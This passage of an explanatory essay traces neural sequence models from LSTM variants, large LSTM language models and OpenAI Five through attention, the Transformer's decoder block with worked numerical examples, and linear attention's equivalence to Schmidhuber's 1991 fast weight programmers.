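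None of the variants was significantly better than the standard cell. Removing either the forget gate or the tanh applied to the cell state before output made results significantly worse on all three tasks. Removing the input or output gate worsened results on speech and handwriting but not on music. Peephole connections, which feed the cell state directly into the gates, were unnecessary, and the equations above omit them. The step size accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in results, so tuning it mattered more than most changes to the cell.

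One variant set the forget gate to $1 - i_t$, so that a cell forgets as much as it takes in. It has fewer weights than the standard cell and did about as well. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified LSTM from 2014, has the same feature. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), a tutorial, counts the GRU among the biggest improvements to the LSTM and cites a 2014 comparison in its favour, but Greff and colleagues describe that comparison's results as mixed.

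Although these networks had at most 200 cells per layer and Schmidhuber was one of the researchers, the study is good evidence that small changes to the cell could bring little further improvement. It doesn't apply to designs that drop the cell altogether.

### Larger LSTMs as language models

In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013), Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues published a benchmark of almost a billion words of news. A model based on counts of sequences of up to five words reached a perplexity of 67.6. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained increasingly large LSTMs on the same benchmark at Google.

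| Model | Total weights (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of up to five words | 1.76 | 67.6 |
| LSTM, 512 cells | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 1,024 cells | 0.82 | 48.2 |
| LSTM, 2,048 cells | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 cells, no dropout | 3.3 | 37.9 |
| LSTM, 8,192 cells, with dropout | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| LSTM, two layers of 8,192 cells | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| The same, reading words letter by letter | 1.04 | 30.0 |

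The total number of weights barely changes in the first three LSTM rows because most of them are in the tables that turn nearly 800,000 different words into numbers and back. The LSTM layers of the two-layer model have only about 151 million weights.

Perplexity fell with every increase in size, and the best models were the largest that fit in a GPU's memory. The best earlier result for a single model was 51.3, from a system with 20 billion weights. Dropout also lowered perplexity by 5.7 points, about as much as going from 2,048 to 8,192 cells. A simple recurrent network of similar size scored about 5 points worse than an LSTM, so the gates helped roughly as much as doubling the number of cells did in the smaller models.

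The best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs. This comes to about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, assuming the speed that another Google team later reported for the two-layer model on the same chips.

This benchmark is a poor test of long memory, though, because its sentences are in random order. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) reports that an LSTM restricted to sequences of about 13 words nearly matched the perplexity of an unrestricted one. An architecture that is better at using distant text would have had little advantage here.

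### Google's translator, and experts between the layers

In the same year Google built a translation system out of LSTMs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a model with eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, with 1,024 units per layer. The model had 278 million weights, and training it on 36 million English–French sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs.

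Google's LSTM system scored 38.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best phrase-based system, which used the older statistical approach, scored 37.0, and an earlier six-layer LSTM scored 31.5. Human raters also scored English-to-French translations from 0 to 6, giving Google's old phrase-based system an average of 4.93, the LSTM system 5.30 and human translators 5.50. Google's headline claim of 60 percent fewer errors refers to ratings like these, in which the new system closed between 58 and 87 percent of the gap between the old one and humans, depending on the languages. The raters saw 500 isolated sentences per language pair, so the ratings don't cover longer texts.

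Wu and colleagues found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. The LSTM cell preserves the signal over time but not from layer to layer, so they added residual connections between layers. Their translation system also used attention, which gave the decoder access to every word of the source sentence. Its results are therefore good evidence for large LSTMs combined with residual connections and attention, but weaker evidence for LSTMs alone.

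Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made LSTM models far bigger without much extra computation. Between two LSTM layers they put a mixture of experts, a layer of up to 131,072 small MLPs, the experts. For each word, a gating network picks a few experts and weights their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

$E_i$ is the output of expert $i$, and $G(x)_i$ is its weight, which is zero for nearly all experts. The program skips every expert with a weight of zero, so adding experts gives the model more parameters but adds hardly any operations per word.

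On the One Billion Word benchmark, the least compute-intensive of their large models reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes through the data, compared with 34.7 for the two-layer LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues. The new model needed about one seventeenth of the operations per word, not counting the word tables, and about one eighth of the GPU time. This gives a compute-equivalent gain of somewhere between 8 and 17, depending on whether one counts GPU time or operations. Another version, with 4.4 billion weights and about as many operations per word as the LSTM, reached 28.0.

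On 100 billion words of news, perplexity kept falling as the model grew to 68 billion weights, where it was 39 percent lower than for an ordinary LSTM with the same compute. Perplexity rose again at 137 billion weights, possibly because each expert was trained on too few words. In translation, a model with 8.7 billion weights scored 40.56 on the English–French test, 1.34 points higher than Google's system, while using 40 percent as many operations per word.

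The LSTM could evidently serve as part of a very large model, but nearly all the added weights were in MLPs outside the recurrent part. The translation model had only five LSTM layers, down from Google's seventeen (counting the two directions of the first layer separately). Shazeer and colleagues thought that experts inside the recurrent step would be much harder to run efficiently, since each step has to wait for the one before.

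### A unit for sentiment

Recurrent networks, which Sutskever later called "not up for the task", produced one well-known result in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM at OpenAI to predict the next byte, roughly the next letter, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It had one layer of 4,096 units and roughly 80 million weights. One pass through the 38 billion bytes took a month on four GPUs, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations by the usual rule of thumb.

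The researchers found a single unit in the network whose value followed the sentiment of the review, although the network had received no sentiment labels. A simple threshold on this unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.9 percent. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network mostly wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. On a smaller set of film reviews, the network's representation scored 91.8 percent, beating the previous record of 90.2 percent set by a combination of 30 models.

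Results outside product and film reviews were weaker. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, using ten thousand times as many labelled examples improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a simple model based on word sequences did slightly better. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and blamed the narrow training data and the byte-by-byte reading, which made the network focus on the last few sentences of a long review. The network stayed fixed in this test and only a simple classifier on top learned from the labels, so the result does not show a limit of LSTMs in general.

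They used a multiplicative LSTM, which learned faster than the standard cell in their early tests and reached a better result in the same time. So at least one change to the cell may have helped at a larger scale than Greff and colleagues tested.

### OpenAI Five

The largest of these training runs produced OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, team OG, by two games to none. The program controlled each of its five characters with a copy of the same network. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), this network had 159 million weights, 84 percent of them in a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units, the same number of units as in the sentiment model.

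The program learned by playing against itself for 180 days, spread over ten months. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. This is about a thousand times the estimated compute for the best language model of 2016, although the program's LSTM was no bigger. The extra compute went into more self-play and larger training batches.

OpenAI then opened the program to the public, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of these, and the program won 99.0 percent of the rest. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided which items the program bought.

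A game lasts about 20,000 of the program's time steps, but *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that training sent the error signal back only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. The hidden state carried over from each 16-step stretch to the next, so the network could use older information if it happened to keep it. For distant rewards, training relied on a running estimate of future reward, which over many games lets earlier actions get credit for a win. The language models also had short limits, 20 words for Jozefowicz and colleagues and 256 bytes for the sentiment model, so in practice none of these systems tested how far back an LSTM can carry an error signal.

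At the end, OpenAI trained a second copy from scratch with the final settings. This took 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original compute, and the new copy won more than 98 percent of its games against the original. The first run had lost much of its compute to changes in the game, the program and the network. This fivefold difference shows that total training compute is an imprecise guide to skill.

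Berner and colleagues conclude that existing methods can reach superhuman play with enough compute. They did not compare the LSTM with another architecture, and they say that cost kept them from testing many design choices. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the game StarCraft II the same year, also had an LSTM at its core. Schmidhuber also lists Dactyl, OpenAI's 2018 robot hand, as a system that used an LSTM.

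### Power laws before the Transformer

The game results show that a trained LSTM could be very good, but they give no scaling law. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu had measured scaling laws two years earlier, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on growing portions of several datasets and looked for the best model size each time, using about 50 years of GPU time. The error fell as a power of the amount of data, $\varepsilon = A\,m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples.

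| Task | Type of network | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTM and a related recurrent network | 0.066 |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent network | 0.094 |
| Translation | LSTM with attention | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | LSTM, with and without attention | 0.299 |
| Image recognition | Convolutional network | 0.309 |

LSTMs kept improving with scale, but only slowly in language. In speech recognition, where $\beta = 0.299$, ten times the data halves the errors. In word prediction, where $\beta = 0.066$, ten times the data lowers the loss by only 14 percent, and halving the loss would take almost 40,000 times the data.

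The models had to grow with the data. A speech model with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. For word prediction, the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the data, so ten times the data needed about five times the weights. The largest models tended to fall short of the curve until the researchers adjusted their training settings.

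*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) argues that this work showed a power law exists but gave no way to predict a particular model's error. This objection matters to an engineer choosing a model, but it is less relevant to whether old architectures improve with scale.

Hestness and colleagues found that LSTMs with two and four layers, and a recurrent network with a quite different internal structure, had almost exactly the same slope $\beta$ on word prediction. Two very different speech models also shared a slope. They concluded that a better architecture lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. If this also held for the Transformer, and for compute as well as data, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM would be constant, which would support the counterfactual reading.

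However, all of their language models were recurrent, and the largest portion of the word data was only about 300 million words of shuffled sentences. An LSTM that improves steadily over this range of data might still improve more slowly than an architecture without recurrence, especially on long texts. Testing this requires training both kinds of network with increasing amounts of compute.

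## What the Transformer removed from recurrent networks, kept and added

Attention began as an addition to recurrent translation systems. In a typical neural translator of 2014, one recurrent network, the encoder, read the source sentence and produced a single vector (a list of numbers). A second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that vector, which was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the vector was a bottleneck, because such translators got much worse as sentences grew longer.

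### Attention inside a recurrent network

Their decoder can use the encoder's hidden state at every source word, and it computes a new weighted average of these states for each word it writes. If $h_j$ is the encoder's state at source word $j$, and $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state just before it writes word $i$, then

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

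Here $a$ is a small MLP that scores how relevant source word $j$ is to the next word of the translation. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The decoder computes its next state from $s_{i-1}$, the word it has just written and the average $c_i$. Every operation is differentiable, so backpropagation trains the scoring network along with the rest of the model, and nobody has to label which French word corresponds to which English one.

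Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation models with and without attention on the same 348 million words. On the English–French test, the model with attention scored 26.75 BLEU and the one without scored 17.82. The model with attention had trained on sentences of up to 50 words, and its scores did not drop even on sentences of 50 words or more. Another model with attention, trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, still scored 21.50. Some of the gain may have come from the attention models' encoder, which had a second recurrent network that read the sentence backwards. An older phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.30, mainly because the neural models had vocabularies of only 30,000 words per language.

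This translator was still a recurrent network, but its record of the source sentence now grew with the sentence's length, so a 50-word sentence gave the decoder 50 states to use. The Transformer's method of keeping every state and averaging over them when needed therefore dates from 2014, and Google's 2016 LSTM translator also used it.

### Dropping the recurrence

Nearly all attention mechanisms before 2017 worked alongside a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept the attention and removed the recurrent network. They objected mainly that a recurrent network must finish one position before starting the next, so it cannot process the positions of a text in parallel during training.

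The Transformer uses self-attention instead of recurrence to carry information between the words of a text. Each position takes a weighted average over positions in the same text. The original model was built for translation and had an encoder and a decoder. Language models such as the GPT series use only the decoder (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*), which is a stack of blocks with the same structure but separate weights.

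### One decoder block, step by step

A block receives a vector $x_t$ of $d$ numbers for each token and returns another vector of the same length. The attention part has four steps:

1. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value: $q_t = W^Q x_t$, $k_t = W^K x_t$ and $v_t = W^V x_t$.
2. The score of token $j$ for token $t$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length: $e_{tj} = q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$.
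3. The causal mask sets the score to $-\infty$ for every token that comes after $t$. Otherwise the model could copy the next token during training without learning to predict it.
4. The softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{tj}$, and the output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$.

An LSTM gate has the form $\sigma(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$. In the first step above, the Transformer keeps the term $Wx_t$ but removes the recurrent term $Uh_{t-1}$, so a token's query, key and value don't depend on what the same layer computed for the previous token.

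Suppose the text so far is "Maria lost her", with keys of four numbers and values of two.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| lost | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| her | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The query of "her" has dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output is

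$$0.67\,(1, 0) + 0.09\,(0, 1) + 0.24\,(1, 1) = (0.91,\ 0.33)$$

About two thirds of the weight is on "Maria", the person "her" refers to. For "lost", the mask removes "her". The two remaining scores are both 1, so the weights are 0.5 each and the output is (0.5, 0.5). "Maria" can attend only to itself, so its output is (1, 0). None of these calculations depends on another's result, so a program can do all three at once.

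In training, the error signal from "her" is multiplied by 0.67 on its way to the value of "Maria". With the same attention weight, the factor would still be 0.67 if the two words were 2,000 tokens apart. In an LSTM whose forget gate stays at 0.99, only 0.004 percent of the signal remains after 1,000 steps. Attention has a milder version of this problem. Before training has concentrated the weights on particular tokens, each token in a text of 1,000 gets about 0.1 percent of the total weight. But this share is inversely proportional to the length of the text, while the LSTM's signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

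Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the softmax trainable. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries a typical score would be around 8 in size. Scores that large would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the slope of the softmax would be close to zero. Even in the small example, skipping the division would raise the weight on "Maria" from 0.67 to 0.87.

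With a single set of attention weights, each token gets only one weighted average, which blurs different kinds of information together. The Transformer therefore runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has a width of 512 and eight heads of width 64. A single full-width head with the same computation scored 0.9 BLEU points lower, and 32 smaller heads scored 0.4 lower.

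A fourth matrix, $W^O$, combines the outputs of the heads. The block adds the result to its input and normalises the sum. Each token's vector $x'$ then goes through an MLP with one hidden layer, which usually has $4d$ units:

$$\text{MLP}(x') = W_2 \max(0,\ W_1 x' + b_1) + b_2$$

The block ends with another residual connection and layer normalisation. Most later models normalise the input to each part instead of the residual sum. The MLP processes every token separately with the same weights, so tokens interact only in the attention part.

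A weighted average comes out the same whatever the order of its terms, so attention needs to get word order from somewhere else. An LSTM gets it by reading the words in sequence. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector before the first block:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(pos/10000^{2i/d}\right)$$

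The waves that encode position have lengths from about 6 to about 63,000 positions, so every position gets a different pattern. "Attention Is All You Need" expected the waves to help the model learn relative positions, because the pattern a fixed number of places further on is always the same linear function of the current one. Letting the model learn a vector for each position worked almost equally well, scoring 25.7 BLEU against 25.8 with the waves.

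After the last block, a matrix and a softmax turn each token's vector into probabilities for the next token. When the model generates text, it appends a token and runs again on the longer text, so generation is still serial, as in a recurrent network.

### Two thirds of a block is a multilayer perceptron

The matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$, $W^V$ and $W^O$ each have $d^2$ weights, counting all heads together, so attention has $4d^2$ weights. The MLP has $8d^2$, because one matrix maps $d$ numbers to $4d$ and another maps them back to $d$. The biases and normalisation add only a few thousand weights at a width of 512. Two thirds of the weights in a standard block are therefore in a multilayer perceptron of the kind researchers trained in the 1980s.

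GPT-3 has 96 blocks with a width of 12,288, so the formula gives $96 \times 12d^2$, or 174 billion weights. OpenAI's figure is 175 billion, and the difference is mostly the table that turns tokens into vectors. About 116 billion of the weights are in MLPs. MLPs had a smaller share of the weights in the original translation model, because every decoder block also had $4d^2$ weights for attention to the source sentence.

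The MLP accounts for a smaller share of the computation than of the weights, because attention also performs operations that use no weights. In the forward pass, applying the weights takes $24d^2$ operations per token in each block, at two operations per weight. Comparing a token with $t$ others and averaging their values takes another $4td$ operations. The two amounts are equal when $t = 6d$, about 3,000 tokens at a width of 512, and the MLP then accounts for a third of the total.

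The size of the MLP also affects translation quality. In experiments by Vaswani and colleagues, halving the MLP's hidden layer lowered the base model's score by 0.4 BLEU points, and doubling it raised the score by 0.4. These changes also altered the total number of weights, so they don't show that weights improve quality more in the MLP than in attention.

### The two designs side by side

The table compares one LSTM layer with one decoder block. Both have width $d$ and read a text of $n$ tokens.

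| | LSTM layer | Transformer block |
|---|---|---|
| Stored after $n$ tokens | Cell state and hidden state: $2d$ numbers | A key and a value for each token: $2nd$ numbers |
| Serial steps in training | $n$ | The same few for any $n$ |
| Longest path between two tokens | $n-1$ steps | One attention step |
| Weights | $8d^2$ | $12d^2$ |
| Operations, forward pass | About $16nd^2$ | About $24nd^2 + 2n^2d$ |

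At a width of 512, an LSTM layer stores 1,024 numbers however long the text is, while a Transformer block stores about a million after 1,000 tokens. Irie and Gershman point out that in practice Transformers have a maximum length, the context window, and lose whatever falls outside it. A Transformer can therefore connect two distant tokens in a single step only when both are inside the window.

Vaswani and colleagues estimate that, for a text of $n$ tokens and a layer of $d$ units, the number of operations is proportional to $n^2d$ in self-attention and to $nd^2$ in a recurrent layer. They conclude that self-attention takes fewer operations when $n$ is smaller than $d$, as it is for most sentences. However, their comparison leaves out the weight matrices and the MLP. With these included, a Transformer block always takes more operations than an LSTM layer of the same width. If it trains faster,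 that is because a chip can do its operations in parallel.

Removing the recurrence also reduces the number of sequential steps a network can apply to a long text. An LSTM layer reading 1,000 tokens can pass an intermediate result through 1,000 nonlinear steps, each building on the last, while a Transformer with six blocks passes a result through six blocks however long the text is. In return, the paths between tokens are short, and training can process all tokens in parallel.

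### Inherited parts and new ones

| Part | Earlier use | Use in the Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Image and speech recognition, among many others | On each token separately |
| Adding to a signal instead of replacing it | LSTM cell state; residual networks | From block to block |
| Layer normalisation | Published in 2016 | Twice in each block |
| Attention | Recurrent translators from 2014 | Between tokens of the same text |
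| Backpropagation and gradient descent | All the networks above | Unchanged |
| Predicting the next token | Recurrent language models | Unchanged |
| No recurrence | Convolutional translators | Without convolution either |
| Self-attention as the only link between positions | No earlier model that turns one sequence into another | New |

Some smaller parts were also new. Noam Shazeer proposed dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the multiple heads and the sine-wave positions. Dot-product attention already existed without the division. Vaswani and colleagues preferred it to Bahdanau's scoring network because it runs as one large matrix multiplication, which chips do quickly. They thought a more elaborate scoring function might work better, since the model got worse when they shortened the keys.

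The two main novelties also had precedents. ByteNet and ConvS2S, two convolutional translators, had already dropped recurrence, but in both, the number of operations needed to connect two words grows with the distance between them. Some earlier models had used self-attention to read texts or to represent single sentences. As far as Vaswani and colleagues knew, the Transformer was the first sequence-to-sequence model in which self-attention replaced both recurrence and convolution.

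### A modest change or a break?

Judged by its parts, the Transformer can reasonably be called a modest change. The essay *You Could've Invented Transformers* calls it "a fancier MLP" with token mixing inspired by recurrent networks. It outlines a tutorial that would start from simple word counts and reach the Transformer in small steps, each fixing a fault in the previous model. The steps introduce learned word vectors, then filters that slide along the text, then the fixed mixing of MLP-Mixer, and finally mixing weights that depend on the tokens themselves.

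The essay presents this as an imaginary history written with hindsight. MLP-Mixer, for instance, came out four years after the Transformer. The essay also calls the step to queries, keys and values the trickiest and "not obvious". Being able to draw a short path afterwards is good evidence that the parts are simple, but it doesn't do much to show that researchers would soon have combined them anyway.

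Other descriptions stress the Transformer's likeness to recurrent networks in particular. According to *Sequence to Sequence Learning*, a summary of one of his talks, Sutskever described the LSTM as a residual network rotated by 90 degrees. The LSTM and the Transformer both preserve a signal by adding to it, the LSTM from token to token and the Transformer from block to block. Irie and Gershman write the two in the same notation, as layers that take an input, update a stored state and produce an output. The LSTM rewrites its state at each token, while the Transformer appends a key and a value. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that a Transformer without the softmax is exactly equivalent to a type of network from the early 1990s.

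Shazeer, who had also worked on Google's largest LSTM language models, compared recurrent networks to steam engines and Transformers to internal combustion. "We could have done the industrial revolution on the steam engine," he said at a 2024 NVIDIA panel, "but it would just have been a pain". This is close to the counterfactual reading that LSTMs would have achieved similar results with more trouble. Shazeer knew both designs well, but his analogy doesn't include an estimate of how much more compute the LSTM would have needed.

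The argument for calling the Transformer a break from recurrent networks is that it removes their defining property, the hidden state's path from one step to the next, even though only a few equations change between an LSTM and a Transformer. This path forces a recurrent network to compute its steps in order. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had made recurrent networks much more computationally efficient, for example by splitting their matrices into smaller factors, but wrote that "the fundamental constraint of sequential computation" remained. All eight LSTM variants that Greff and colleagues tested have this constraint because they keep the path between hidden states.

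At the same panel, Llion Jones, another of the Transformer's inventors, recalled that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it got better. This fits the idea that attention accounted for most of the model's performance, but the anecdote doesn't identify the removed parts, so it is weak evidence against recurrence in particular.

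The best-known testimony that the Transformer broke with recurrence is Ilya Sutskever's account that OpenAI switched because recurrent networks struggled with long-range connections. In HackerNoon's *An Interview With Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, he says the Transformer's advantage was clear "literally the next day" after the paper appeared. OpenAI had already done a lot of work on recurrent language models, so its quick switch suggests that its researchers saw more than a small improvement.

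The decision is weaker evidence about what LSTMs could have learned. OpenAI's recurrent model of Amazon reviews was trained with the error signal sent back over only 256 bytes, roughly 50 words, so it had little chance to learn longer connections directly. The decision also applied only to language models, since OpenAI Five still relied on an LSTM in 2019.

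## When a Transformer is exactly a recurrent network

A Transformer layer becomes a recurrent network if you remove the softmax from its attention. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues derived this in a few lines of algebra in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). Researchers call the resulting operation linear attention because the computation it requires grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to the square of the length.

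### From attention to a recurrence

Attention weights each earlier token by how well its key matches the current query. If "sim" is the function that measures the match, the output for token $t$ is

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{j\le t} \text{sim}(q_t, k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_{j\le t} \text{sim}(q_t, k_j)}$$

The standard Transformer uses $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$, which makes this formula the softmax average. The exponential ties the query and the key together, so a program has to compute it separately for every pair of tokens. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced it with $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where the feature map $\phi$ is a fixed function that transforms the query and the key separately. The top of the fraction can then take a different form:

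$$\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,\big(\phi(k_j)^{\top}\phi(q_t)\big) = \Big(\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}\Big)\,\phi(q_t)$$

On the left, the program compares the query with every key. On the right, it adds up the keys and values first, which doesn't require the query, and applies the query once at the end. The sum in brackets is a matrix, $S_t$, and each new token adds one term to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad y_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t^{\top}\phi(q_t)}$$

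The vector $z_t$ is a running normaliser that makes the weights add up to 1. These equations describe a recurrent network with $S_t$ and $z_t$ as its hidden state. It updates the state at each token and computes its output from the state and the current query.

The state $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text is. With the eight heads of width 64 in the original base Transformer, it has 32,768 numbers per layer. That is 32 times as many as an LSTM layer of the same width stores, and as many as an ordinary Transformer block stores after 32 tokens.

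Katharopoulos and colleagues used a feature map that equals $x+1$ for positive numbers and $e^x$ for negative ones, so the weights are always positive. They first trained models to generate MNIST digits pixel by pixel. The linear model scored 0.644 bits per pixel and the softmax model 0.621 (lower is better), but the linear model generated 317 times as many images per second. Part of this speed-up came from the softmax model recomputing all the earlier keys and values for every pixel instead of storing them.

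Both models trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs for a week on one GPU. The linear model did slightly better, at 3.40 bits against 3.47, because it completed about three times as many passes over the data.

A speech recognition test had an LSTM in it as well.

| Model | Phoneme error rate | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM reading in both directions | 10.94% | 1,047 |
| Transformer with linear attention | 8.08% | 824 |
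| Transformer with softmax | 5.12% | 2,711 |

Dropping the softmax cut the Transformer's lead over the LSTM by about half. The comparison is rough because the LSTM had three layers and the Transformers had nine. These models read the whole recording at once, so the test measures the effect of dropping the softmax, not the effect of running the layer as a recurrence.

### What happens when two keys overlap

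The matrix $S_t$ works as a memory. Adding $v\,\phi(k)^{\top}$ writes the value $v$ under the key $k$, and multiplying by a query reads a value back. To see how well this works, we can leave out the normaliser and the feature map, and let each value be a single number. The state is then a pair of numbers.

| Write | State afterwards | Reading (1, 0) | Reading (0, 1) | Reading (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
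| 3 under (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5 under (0, 1) | (3, 5) | 3 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 under (0.6, 0.8), by addition | (9, 13) | 9 | 13 | 15.8 |
| 10 under (0.6, 0.8), by the delta rule | (5.52, 8.36) | 5.52 | 8.36 | 10 |

The first two keys are perpendicular, so the memory returns both values exactly. The third key overlaps with both, so simply adding its value to the memory changes what the first two keys return, and the third key itself returns 15.8 instead of 10. Keys with $d$ components can have at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a head of width 64 can store at most 64 values without interference. Schlag and colleagues identified this limit in 2021.

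They also proposed a better way of writing, based on the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. The last row of the table applies it to the state (3, 5):

1. Read the state with the new key: $0.6\times3 + 0.8\times5 = 5.8$.
2. Subtract the result from the new value: $10 - 5.8 = 4.2$.
3. Write only the difference under the new key, which adds $4.2\times(0.6,\ 0.8) = (2.52,\ 3.36)$ to the state.

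The new key now returns exactly 10. The first key returns 5.52, which is still wrong but closer to 3 than before. No update rule could get all three right here, because only the state (3, 5) returns the first two values correctly, and it gives 5.8 for the third key. In general form, the update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - S_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big)\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

The layer computes the write strength $\beta_t$ from the current token. When $\beta_t$ is 0, the layer writes nothing, and when it is 1, the layer fully replaces the old value, provided the key has length 1. According to Irie and Gershman, this design, called DeltaNet, has consistently outperformed simple addition in language modelling, video games, time-series classification and image generation.

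The delta rule closely resembles Rosenblatt's rule for the perceptron, which also changes the weights by the error times the input. The state of a DeltaNet layer is in effect a small one-layer network that the layer trains as it processes the text. Even a layer that updates its state by simple addition can do something similar. Irie and Gershman describe a construction in which Johannes von Oswald and colleagues chose the weights of a linear-attention layer by hand so that processing a list of examples carries out a step of gradient descent on those examples.

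### The fast weight programmers of 1991

In a March 1991 technical report, Schmidhuber proposed a system of two networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network, whose weights change only during training, reads each input and computes changes to the fast network's weights. The fast weights act as short-term memory. Researchers now call this system a fast weight programmer.

In one version, the slow network produces two vectors at each step and adds their outer product to the fast weights. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention does the same thing: $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are the slow network, $S_t$ is the fast network's weight matrix, and the two vectors are the key and the value. The only difference is the normaliser $z_t$, which the 1991 version lacks. Irie and Gershman report that later linear-attention models also work without it.

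Fast weights were meant to give a network more memory. A recurrent network with $H$ units has $H$ numbers that change as it reads, but about $H^2$ weights, which stay fixed. If the weights can also change, the network can store what it has read in about $H^2$ numbers. The journal version, Schmidhuber's *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), presents the method as an alternative to recurrent networks, since the method's two networks are both feedforward. Whether linear attention counts as recurrent therefore depends on whether we treat $S_t$ as a hidden state or as the weights of a second network.

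The early tests were tiny. The 1992 paper has two experiments with time delays of unknown length. In one task, the system has to link two signals across such a delay. A modern reconstruction, cybertronai's *fast-weights-unknown-delay*, uses six inputs per step: a four-bit pattern, a signal to store and a signal to recall. Schmidhuber's *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991) used fast weights to attach contents to variable names for as long as a task required. An attention layer similarly stores a value under a key.

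Parts of the idea are even older. Irie and Gershman trace memories built from outer products to the 1960s and early 1970s, and networks with fast-changing weights to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981. Those systems could not learn what to write to memory, and Schmidhuber added a way to train this by gradient descent. The regrouping of the sum also has a precedent in 1964 work on the perceptron by Mark Aizerman and colleagues. A trained perceptron's weights are a sum of its training examples, so one can compute its output either from the weights or by comparing the new input with each stored example. Similarly, one can compute linear attention either with a matrix or by comparing a query with stored keys.

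### Who invented the Transformer?

Based on this equivalence, Schmidhuber calls the network of March 1991 "the first Transformer variant" in *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990–1991* (2020, since updated). He names it the unnormalised linear Transformer and says it had to use less computation than Google's version, because no journal in 1991 would have accepted a network whose computation grew with the square of the input length. He also points out that he had already written of learning "internal spotlights of attention" in his 1993 paper on a recurrent extension.

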